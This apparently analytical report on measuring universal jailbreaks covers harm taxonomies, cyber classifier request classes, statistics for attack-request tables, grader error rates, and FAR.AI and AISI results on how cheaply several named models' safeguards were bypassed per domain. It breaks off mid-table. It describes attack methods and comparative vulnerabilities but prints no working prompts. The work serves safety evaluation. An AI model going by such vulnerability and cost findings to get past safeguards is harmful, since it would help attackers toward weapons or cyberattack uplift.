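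Policy violations, illegal content and severe harm can each occur without the others. An erotic story about two adults breaks Anthropic's and Google's policies, but is lawful in many countries and endangers nobody. A pirated novel breaks the law and the policies without enabling severe harm. An engineer who uses a model to test her employer's power-plant controls with full permission breaks no law and no Anthropic rule, but the model's findings could help an attacker who stole them to cut off a city's electricity.

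### Fiction, textbooks, chemistry and system prompts

Most violent fiction breaks no policy or law and doesn't help anyone cause harm. Ghosh and colleagues allow a character in a story to urge an accomplice to go through with a bank robbery, but they don't allow the model to encourage a robbery in its own voice. Google allows exceptions to its policy on artistic grounds. This tolerance doesn't extend to sexualising minors, which Anthropic bans even in fiction and roleplay.

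A story can enable severe harm only if it contains real instructions, such as a working method recited by a chemist in a novel. A scene with an invented method may look alarming but be useless. Knight and colleagues criticise jailbreak tests that count useless answers as successes, including answers with invented locations or instructions that would not work.

Textbook facts also do little harm by themselves. AILuminate's graders accept information that is generic, high-level and too indirect to act on, giving the chatbot roughly the latitude they would give a search engine. They are stricter when the user shows malicious intent, so the same paragraph on toxicology can be acceptable in one conversation and a violation in another, even though it enables the same things in both. Some information, such as bomb-making recipes, is unacceptable even though it is already online. Ghosh and colleagues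 add that a model can go beyond common knowledge by assembling available facts into a plan of action, which may be much more useful to an attacker than any of the individual facts.

Dual-use chemistry is the hardest of these cases because its legality depends on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Anthropic's policy forbids work on chemical weapons and their precursors but doesn't forbid chemistry in general. The same question about a reaction may therefore be lawful and within policy when a pesticide maker asks it but unlawful and against policy when a poisoner does, and a model often can't tell which of them is asking.

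Testers can still judge whether the answer would enable severe harm by asking what a malicious reader could do with it, regardless of who typed the question. That judgement does not establish whether the actual user broke a law, and a report on a chemistry jailbreak should not imply that it does.

The last case is a leaked system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. People who extract one often announce that they have jailbroken the model. Extracting the prompt may violate a ban on circumventing restrictions, and the prompt might contain a business's confidential material, but the leak doesn't normally help anyone hurt people. Anthropic does not treat leaks of Claude's system prompt as a cybersecurity risk or try to prevent them, and it publishes these prompts itself.

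### Four classes of cyber request

In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four classes of request: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The company accepts that every security capability has some defensive value, so it can't limit the prohibited class to things only criminals do.

Anthropic prohibits requests that are overtly criminal, that have relatively little direct defensive benefit, or that contribute to a very high degree of harm. These include requests for ransomware and other malicious software, and for help sabotaging physical processes such as water treatment, stealing data, or attacking the systems that route internet traffic. Anthropic says all of these help attackers far more than they help defenders.

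Defenders routinely use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection or copying data out of a network, to test their own monitoring. Anthropic blocks requests for these techniques because they could do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. It says it may later add items to the prohibited class or remove them.

High-risk dual use covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, extend their access once inside and write exploits. It also includes security assessments of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. The technical content may be identical in a crime and in an authorised test, so the boundary depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier can't establish from the wording of a request. Fable 5's classifiers should therefore block this class as well as the prohibited one,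 but only until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

Searching for software vulnerabilities can be either high-risk or low-risk dual use. Anthropic classes a search as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if other models or tools already can. It reasons that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly, a view it shares with the security community and the US government. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or a patch, so Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

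This boundary moves as rival models improve. A request that was high-risk in January may be low-risk by June, even if neither the request nor Fable 5 has changed. The rule makes sense as a way to limit uplift, but it is hard for outside testers to apply, because they have to know what every other widely available model can find before deciding how serious a bypass is.

Low-risk dual use also includes gathering public information about people or networks, scanning publicly accessible systems and testing encryption protocols. These activities tend to be defensive, and Anthropic does not consider them highly concerning. It expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin.

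Benign use has little or no potential for abuse. It includes writing secure code, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents and teaching. If the classifiers block one of these requests, Anthropic considers this probably a mistake. Analysing malicious software to understand it is benign, while debugging or improving it is prohibited. Both tasks require much the same skill, but analysis helps defenders understand a threat, whereas debugging or improving the software makes it more effective for an attacker.

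The four classes do not match Anthropic's usage policy. The policy permits security testing with the system owner's authorisation, yet Fable 5's classifiers should block much of it unless the user has obtained adjusted access. The policy also forbids scams, but the cyber classifiers do not cover scams that involve no malware. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Evaluators who treated every block as a violation would wrongly accuse honest testers, and they would miss fraud if they assumed that every unblocked answer was permitted.

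The classes also show that a narrow jailbreak can be more dangerous than a broad one. A jailbreak that unlocked only malware development would work on fewer kinds of request than one that unlocked every low-risk request, but it would be far more dangerous.

### Why counting categories misleads

The number of harm categories a jailbreak unlocks depends heavily on who drew up the list. A fabricated announcement from an election authority could fall under three of Anthropic's headings, for disinformation, deceptive campaigns and interference with democracy, but mainly under one of Google's. The number can also change when a company edits its policy. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had regrouped the prohibited behaviours without adding any new policies.

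AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 categories. A jailbreak that made a model answer every prompt about indiscriminate weapons and no others would succeed in one category and on 8.3% of the prompts. A jailbreak that made it answer every prompt about hate, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice, and no others, would succeed in five categories and on 41.7% of the prompts. By either measure, the second would look five times as bad.

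FORTRESS would rank the same two jailbreaks in the opposite order because it uses a different list of prompts. Its weapons domain contains four of the ten subdomains and 180 of the 500 prompts (36%). The second jailbreak would unlock almost nothing that FORTRESS tests.

Counting violations also gives each one within a category equal weight. AILuminate's graders mark each answer as violating or not. For specialised advice, they look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct. Sound advice on a tax return without a warning to consult a professional therefore adds as much to the overall score as usable help with a nerve agent. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a gradient of safety instead of a yes-or-no judgement.

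AILuminate also acknowledges that the benchmark records each violation under the prompt's category, even if the answer is harmful in another way. For example, if a request for defamation produces an answer that contains no defamation but helps with a crime, the benchmark still records the violation under defamation. Separate grades for each category help readers see where a model is weak, but they don't correct this error.

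These faults don't show that the lesser categories are unimportant. Far more people want to cheat someone out of money than want to build a biological weapon, and a small harm that happens thousands of times adds up. A rough way to compare two uses of a jailbreak is to estimate the expected damage from each:

expected damage = number of users × chance that each causes an additional incident × loss per incident

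Whether a jailbreak causes more expected damage through scams or through a large attack can depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 people use a jailbreak for scams, that each has a 5% chance of causing an additional loss, and that the average loss is $3,000. The expected damage is $3 million. Suppose also that ten people use it to plan an attack that would cost $10 billion, and that the model's help gives each an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected damage is $1 million, less than from the scams. If the additional chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $10 million, more than from the scams.

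Self-harm is an even clearer case, because a definition of severe harm based on scale excludes a single suicide. Ghosh and colleagues commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to look for unacceptable answers that ordinary annotators might miss. The group developed a way to judge answers by the degree of suicidal thinking in the user's message. A count of categories can't capture this kind of risk, because an answer that is harmless to most readers may be dangerous to someone in crisis.

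The objection is right that safety testing should cover these harms, but it gives less support for ranking universal jailbreaks by the number of categories they unlock. The main risk for a person in crisis is how often safeguards fail for people who make little or no effort to defeat them. A fraudster can often turn to another tool. The long projects that benefit most from a reusable jailbreak are mostly in weapons and cyberattack, where a single success could also do irreversible damage.

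Knight and colleagues suggest that developers may invest too little in safeguards against unlikely but very damaging events. Adding up results across categories makes this neglect easier to overlook, because a model can improve its total by refusing more insults while its protection against weapons requests gets worse. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks treats breadth as only one of four factors.

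## How to measure an attack that works on many requests

A universal jailbreak and a collection of narrow ones can produce the same attack success rate. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record which attack succeeded on which request. The simplest record is a table with a row for each attack and a column for each harmful request. A cell contains 1 if the attack got harmful compliance on that request and 0 if it didn't.

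### Four summaries of one table

Suppose the table has m attacks and n requests, and let xᵢⱼ be the result of attack i on request j. Evaluators can then calculate four summaries:

| Summary | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ | Share of all cells that contain a 1 |
| Union success | (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ | Share of requests that at least one attack breaks |
| Highest coverage | maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ | Share of requests that the best single attack breaks |
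| Count above a threshold t in domain D | Number of attacks i for which (1/n_D) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≥ t, summing only over the n_D requests in D | Number of attacks that are universal in that domain, if t is the standard for universality |

Highest coverage is always at least as high as mean success, because the best attack does at least as well as the average one. Union success is always at least as high as highest coverage, because it includes every request the best attack breaks, plus any that only other attacks break.

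Suppose two systems are each tested with the same 10 attacks and 100 requests. In system A, each attack works on a different 10 requests. In system B, one attack works on all 100 and the other nine work on none.

| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 10% | 10% |
| Union success | 100% | 100% |
| Highest coverage | 10% | 100% |
| Attacks with at least 75% coverage | 0 | 1 |

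An attacker who needs 20 answers would fail far more often against system A than against system B, but a report that gave only the first two summaries would make the systems look equally safe. If the attacker doesn't know in advance which attack will work, each answer from system A takes 5.5 tries on average, so 20 answers take about 110 tries, of which 90 fail. In system B, the attacker fails 4.5 times on average before finding the attack that works, and then never fails again. Account monitoring therefore has 20 times as many failures to detect in system A.

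Highest coverage is therefore the best single measure of universality. Union success is more useful when one answer could do serious damage, because it shows which requests anyone could unlock with the attacks tested. Mean success is the least informative because it depends heavily on which attacks the tester included. Adding 90 useless attacks to system B's table would cut the mean to 1% and leave the other three summaries unchanged.

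The gaps can be nearly as wide in real data. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one attack method in 36 settings on three small open-weight models, using 100 requests. With each setting as a row, mean success on Mistral-7B was 15.9%, highest coverage was 81% and union success was 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 2.7%, 17% and 43%.

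Maple and colleagues recommend reporting union success alongside a measure of how unrepresentative the best setting is, defined as (highest coverage − mean success) / highest coverage. It would be 0 for system A and 0.9 for system B. The measure helps spot a flattering headline figure, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous an attack is. For example, it was 0.80 for Mistral-7B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B, although the best setting succeeded on almost five times as many requests on Mistral.

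### How many tries a cell represents

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a 1 means "at least one success in K tries", a tester can get more 1s in the table by raising K, without improving any attack.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are unsound for this reason. They took 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers unusually varied. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries per request, and 31% for the unmodified requests, with one try each. The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable,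 but the extra tries may account for most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage.

Testers can check for this by adding a row with no attack and giving it as many tries as every other row. That row also helps them find requests that were never harmful. If a model answers a request without a jailbreak, that request's column raises the coverage of every attack in the table. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had filed under political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

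### Why 1,000 cells are not 1,000 tests

System B's table has 1,000 cells. A tester who treated them as independent would report a mean of 10% with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. That standard error is much too small, because all the cells in a row share one attack. If a classifier detects that attack, it will probably block it whatever the request.

In system B, an attack's result on one request determines its results on the other 99. The table therefore contains only ten independent results, one for each attack, and the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10), or about 9.5 percentage points.

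Most real tables fall somewhere in between. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent results a table is worth:

effective number of results = mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two results from the same attack. With ρ = 1, as in system B, the 1,000 cells provide only as much information as 10 independent results. Even with ρ = 0.1, they provide only as much as about 92.

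Ignoring this dependence can lead a tester to declare a weak system safe. Suppose system B's ten attacks came from a large pool in which one attack in ten breaks every request. Another tester who drew ten attacks at random from the pool would have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of missing all the universal ones and reporting 0% on every summary. Testing 10,000 requests instead of 100 wouldn't lower that chance, so the tester would need more attacks, preferably varied ones.

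Requests can also overlap. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list. Earlier researchers had selected these 50 to avoid near-duplicates, but three still concern breaking into government databases, so an attack that succeeds on one of them has a good chance of succeeding on all three.

Someone who tests hundreds of attacks and reports the one with the highest coverage is also partly selecting for luck, so the best attack's coverage is likely to be lower on requests not used in the search.

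### Separate results for each domain

An average over several domains can hide a complete failure of the safeguards in one of them. Suppose a test has 180 fraud requests and 20 biology requests, and an attack works on all the biology requests but none of the fraud ones. Its overall success rate is 10%, or 50% if the tester averages the two domains with equal weight. Neither figure shows that the safeguards failed on every biology request.

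Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of average they use, since the results differ whenever categories differ in size. For universal jailbreaks, it is better not to average across domains at all. Testers can calculate all four summaries within each domain and report the worst domain at least as prominently as the total. In FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues never pool requests from different domains.

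### The choice of threshold

The number of universal jailbreaks in a system depends on how much coverage an attack needs to qualify. The full results that Maple and colleagues published for Mistral-7B make it possible to count the qualifying settings at several thresholds:

| Coverage above | Settings that qualify, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 90% | 0 |

Two researchers using different thresholds could truthfully report five universal jailbreaks and none for this model. Changing the threshold can also reverse a comparison between systems. For example, at a 5% threshold, system A has ten qualifying attacks and system B has one, but at 75%, system A has none and system B still has one.

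Timm and colleagues describe their threshold for a universal attack as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another. An attack that succeeds on exactly 54 of a domain's 72 requests, or 75%, is universal only under the second description.

Chance affects the result more when a domain is tested with few requests. An attack that would break 65% of all possible requests in a domain has about a 12% chance of breaking at least 16 out of 20 chosen at random, and so passing a 75% threshold. If a tester tries hundreds of such attacks, dozens will pass by luck.

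The count also depends on what the tester treats as a separate attack. The two settings that exceeded 75% on Mistral-7B differ in only one parameter, so they probably exploit the same weakness, and fixing it might stop both. A system vulnerable to 50 variants of one universal jailbreak may be easier to fix than one vulnerable to three unrelated jailbreaks.

No single threshold suits every purpose, because some projects need every answer and others don't. Evaluators can publish the count at every threshold from 0 to 100% as a curve and let readers choose. They can also name one threshold for the headline figure in advance, so that nobody can pick the most convenient one after seeing the results.

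### Deciding whether an answer counts

All of these calculations require a person or program to score each answer as a success (1) or a failure (0). The simplest method is refusal detection, in which a program searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This is quick and repeatable, but the program can't distinguish a useful answer from an irrelevant one.

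In an extreme example, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in several ways. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to refusal detection, but in only 2.7% according to a language model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

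Researchers introduced two well-known alternatives in 2024. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, provided a standard set of requests and a classifier trained to give a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, used graded scoring. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates its specificity s and its convincingness c from 1 to 5. The score is:

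score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0, and an answer rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues applied these criteria with a newer model as the grader and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The formula gives credit for partial help, but it has no separate term for whether the answer is correct or complete, so a detailed, confident answer that would never work can score 1.

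To test the best-defended systems, evaluators now mostly use rubrics, each listing what a harmful answer to a particular request would contain. Sharma and colleagues graded answers this way when testing Anthropic's classifiers. Timm and colleagues adapted the approach by collecting ten answers to each request from a jailbroken open-weight model, discarding those that didn't comply, and listing the harmful elements in the rest. They count an answer as a success only if automated graders find that it complies, addresses the original request, and contains at least half of the listed elements.

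A rubric makes it harder for an off-topic or vague answer to pass. However, if the model that supplied the sample answers made a mistake, other models may earn points for repeating it. Writing a good rubric also requires handling dangerous information, which is one reason testers seldom publish theirs in full.

No single benchmark has replaced the 2024 pair, and academic researchers still use both. Maple and colleagues graded their results with HarmBench's classifier in 2026. These older tools are adequate for a rough comparison of attacks on small models, but a provider testing whether its biology safeguards work needs a grader that can recognise a substantive biology answer.

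Expert review is the slowest method, but it is the only one that can establish whether a technical answer would work. Human grading often doesn't establish this. For example, the people who checked FAR.AI's automated graders were experienced red-teamers but not subject specialists. They required technical answers to be specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess their accuracy, but did not establish that accuracy themselves. A practical compromise is to grade every answer automatically and have specialists review a random sample, plus every answer on which the automated graders disagree.

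### How far automated graders overcount

Two recent studies compared automated graders with human judgement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, used 200 AdvBench requests, five attack methods and four older models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Five graduate students judged the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. Averaging the published results over all 20 combinations of attack and model gives these success rates:

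| Grader | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 11.1% |
| Refusal detection | 70.0% |
| GPT-4, scoring harmfulness | 38.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 35.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' own grader | 9.7% |

The widely used GPT-4 grader overstated success by 27 percentage points on average, giving a rate more than three times the human figure. Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to graders that check for harmful content but not whether it answers the question. In their example, a model asked about physical assault wrote about attacks on the internet, and earlier graders counted this as a success.

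Their own grader compares each answer with a reference that lists what a complete response should cover, then classifies the answer as a refusal or as irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. The reference seems to matter a great deal, since the same grader's average rose from 9.7% to 18.5% without it.

Overcounting also changed which attack looked best. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the GPT-4 grader gave one attack a success rate of 50.0% and another 24.5%, while the students gave them 6.5% and 8.0%. So researchers can't assume that using the same grader for every attack will cancel out its errors.

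Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at harder cases in *JailMeter*. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, and removed answers that contained a refusal phrase. That left 330 answers for people to label. An answer passed if it showed an understanding of the question and was complete, clear and relevant. Based on the published results, only 73 of the 330 (22%) appear to have passed, although a program that searched for those refusal phrases would have counted all 330 as successful attacks.

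Huang and colleagues then tested eight existing graders. They measured precision, the share of answers marked successful that really were, and recall, the share of real successes that the grader found. HarmBench's grading prompt had 52.7% precision and 80.8% recall, so nearly half of the answers it marked successful were not. The grader from JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, had 98.6% recall but only 23.6% precision, barely higher than if it had marked every answer successful.

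StrongREJECT erred in the other direction and missed most real successes, with a recall of 25.7%. Two other graders found no real successes, yet one was still 77.9% accurate because most answers were failures. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose a grader when successes are rare.

Huang and colleagues' new grader reached 93.2% precision and 94.5% recall. It first extracts the parts of an answer relevant to the question, then judges only those. Huang and colleagues also chose the labelling standard, as Liu and colleagues did for their grader, so both graders had an advantage over tools built for other definitions of success. An independent team would need to repeat the comparisons with its own labels.

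StrongREJECT overcounted in one study and undercounted in the other. The studies used different answers and standards for success, and the result may also depend on which language model applies StrongREJECT's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a grader shown to be accurate with one underlying model may not be accurate with another.

Subtracting 27 points from results for current systems would also be a mistake, because both studies labelled answers from models that are weak by current standards. Such models often fail to follow a complicated prompt and produce useless answers. A more capable model may produce fewer useless answers once its safeguards fail, so the overcount could be smaller. The studies are better evidence that testers must check their grader on the models and attacks they are testing.

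### What grading errors do to the summaries

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grading errors on a success rate. If the true rate is α, the expected reported rate is:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of requests against each of two systems. If the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system's answers, the measured success rate will be 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second system's answers, the measured rate will be 46%. The first system looks less safe, even though the grader is 80% accurate on both.

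False positives distort union success the most, because one wrong 1 in a request's column marks that request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 independent attempts per request, a grader with a false positive rate of only 1% would report about 39.5% of requests as broken even if every attempt had failed. Highest coverage is much less sensitive to scattered errors. At the same error rate, the best of 50 useless attacks would rarely appear to break more than 5% of 100 requests.

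Scoring errors that cluster on one attack can make it look like a universal jailbreak when it hardly works. On Vicuna, refusal detection gave the translation attacks a success rate of 100%, while the graded score gave them 6%.

False negatives can push a universal jailbreak's measured success rate below the threshold, so that testers miss it. In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's graders counted 2.3% of failed answers as successes and 23.6% of successful answers as failures. If those rates applied equally to every attack, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a reported 75% on average. A threshold that looks lenient may therefore be very strict, so testers should publish their grader's error rates beside it, separately for each domain and attack method if they have enough labelled answers.

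Readers can correct for some of these problems if they have the individual results. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't reanalyse earlier experiments because researchers had kept too little detail, so they had to run new ones. If researchers published a table of results for each attack and request, with the number of tries and the grader's version, others could recalculate every summary statistic without seeing the attacks or the harmful answers.

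## How far one jailbreak reaches across kinds of harm

A jailbreak that works in one harm domain often works in others, but it tends to fail in domains that the provider guards with dedicated classifiers. The most detailed evidence comes from FAR.AI, which ran the same 1,500 attacks in five domains and recorded the results separately for each. In experiments on small open models, refusals of quite different requests seem to rely partly on the same internal features, which may explain why a jailbreak can work across domains.

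### 1,500 attacks on 360 requests

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They sent every attack through the companies' own APIs, so whatever safeguards the companies apply there were in place. The test included 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack.

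Half of the requests in each domain ask for specific technical content that has little legitimate use, without mentioning a harmful purpose. The other half are less technical but make the harmful purpose clear. An attack that worked on every request of one kind and none of the other would score 50%, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

Two specialists rated each technical request. They disagreed more often about chemistry and explosives, where weapons work overlaps with industry and teaching, so some requests in those domains may be closer to dual use. This matters little because the models almost never answered the requests without a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without one, Fable 5 answered none, Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, none of them in chemistry.

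The attacks combined techniques that are mostly public. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. All were static, and the red-teamer did not tailor them to any model or domain.

Testing every attack on every request against all four models would have taken 2.16 million trials. Timm and colleagues saved most of that by testing in three stages:

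1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54.

The first stage took 240,000 trials and would discard few good attacks, since an attack with a 75% chance of success on each request would pass it about 97% of the time. Each attack went through the stages separately for every model and domain, so it could drop out in biology but continue in cyber.

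Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the three automated graders, whose joint verdict matched the human label in 89% of cases. The graders had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. These rates may be slightly too low because reviewers rechecked only the 84 answers on which people and graders had disagreed, which could remove apparent errors but not reveal new ones. Before that review, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

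### Which domains gave way

Two of the four models had many universal jailbreaks and the other two had none. The counts below include every attack that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
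| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expert-guided attacks were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 (77% compared with 6.3%) and about 26 times as often on Gemini (46% compared with 1.8%). FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), combines the counts from both searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini. These are distinct combinations, but many probably exploit the same few weaknesses because the red-teamer relied on a small set of effective techniques.

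Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, while the expert-guided ones were much more likely to work in three or more. The success rate required to count as universal may explain much of this difference, so the results don't necessarily show that experts build a different, broader kind of attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of chemical requests and 70% of requests in three other domains. If the threshold lies between those rates, the attack counts as universal only in the chemical domain, although it is nearly as useful in the other three. A slightly stronger version would count as universal in all four.

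The success rates support this reading. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model by success rate for each set of attacks, and the two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random attacks. They were also stronger, which alone would put more of them over the threshold in more domains.

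Biology was the exception. No attack of either kind was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, and the random search found no such attack on Gemini either. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 therefore covered at most four of the five domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this coverage by saying $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical results, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

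The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders missed a third of real successes there, the largest share in any domain, compared with 11.4% in cyber. If they missed a third of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that obtained harmful help on all 72 biology requests would score about 48 on average and have less than a one in ten chance of reaching the 54 needed to count as universal.

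The true miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since ten of them qualified in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Biology was clearly harder to break reliably, but human labellers confirmed 60 harmful biology answers in their sample, all from Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All of these results come from static attacks in short exchanges, and a different kind of test could rank the models differently. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests by the networking company Cisco of 15 closed models, mostly older ones. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed fairly often against single messages but had the lowest failure rate of the 15, about 8%, against attackers who adapted over several turns. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, about a tracker run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports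 that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Timm and colleagues ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, turning reasoning on roughly halved the attacks' success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast. Safeguards may therefore be weaker at lower reasoning levels than FAR.AI's results suggest.

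### What the cost figures mean

FAR.AI calculated its headline average costs by dividing what it spent on the random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search produced. This implies that the search cost about $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and finding 50 near-copies of it is little better than finding it once. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests random attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal one. In simplified form:

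expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack tested × attacks tested before one qualifies

The modelled attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then runs the survivors on about 100 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. If the attacks that qualify closely resemble one another, the model assumes that the attacker must test more attacks before finding one. This gives a cost for each domain:

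| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

For Fable 5 and Sol, the estimated search cost is more than $14,200 in every domain, which is a statistical floor. When the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues assumed an expected three successes in the pool, because a pool with that expectation would still produce none about 5% of the time. They then calculated the cost of a search at that rate. Biology on Grok 4.5 has the same floor as every domain on Fable 5, so the floor can't show which is better defended. It also applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way.

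The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. If the modelled attacker skipped the eight-request screen, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost between $719 and $954 in the four domains that failed. On Gemini it would cost between $1,900 and $6,200, and the cheapest domain would be explosives instead of chemical weapons. The announcement gives $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5, which is presumably the simple average for that domain. By that figure, cyber is Grok's weakest domain, but by modelled cost it is the strongest of the four that failed.

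The order of the models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the threshold, the size of the screen and several other settings, Grok 4.5 was always the easiest to jailbreak, Gemini came next, and the other two stayed at the bottom of the scale. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are poor evidence about which of two vulnerable domains is easier to break.

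They also understate what an outsider would pay. The calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it counts only the price of using the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of replacing accounts that the provider bans.

### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for the rest

AISI found a similar pattern within a single model. Its testers needed five hours to jailbreak the model for biological misuse, about 30 times as long as the ten minutes they needed for other harms. Davies attributes the gap to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards against a narrow set of biological requests.

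That gap was wider than the tenfold difference he reported between companies. Among the latest models at the time of his talk, in late 2025, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The subject of a request may therefore be a better guide to how well a model is protected than the company that made it. Davies also uses the difference between domains to explain what happens when a company reports that a new model is robust and people quickly post harmful outputs from it on social media. Both can be right, because they are testing different requests.

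The comparison is a limited measure of how far one jailbreak reaches. Davies did not name the model, he grouped all the other harms together, and he called time "a pretty rough metric". His figures also don't show whether the five-hour jailbreak worked on the other harms. It may well have, since it had to defeat the strongest safeguards on the system. But an attack designed to exploit weaknesses in a biology classifier might be useless for a request about fraud.

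### Where classifiers stop a jailbreak

A classifier protects only the subjects it covers. If it covers only biology, a jailbreak that defeats the model's own refusals can fail there and still work on other subjects.

Timm and colleagues measured part of this protection. They sent their requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system rejected one before the model produced an answer. These are the averages for the two kinds of request:

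| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
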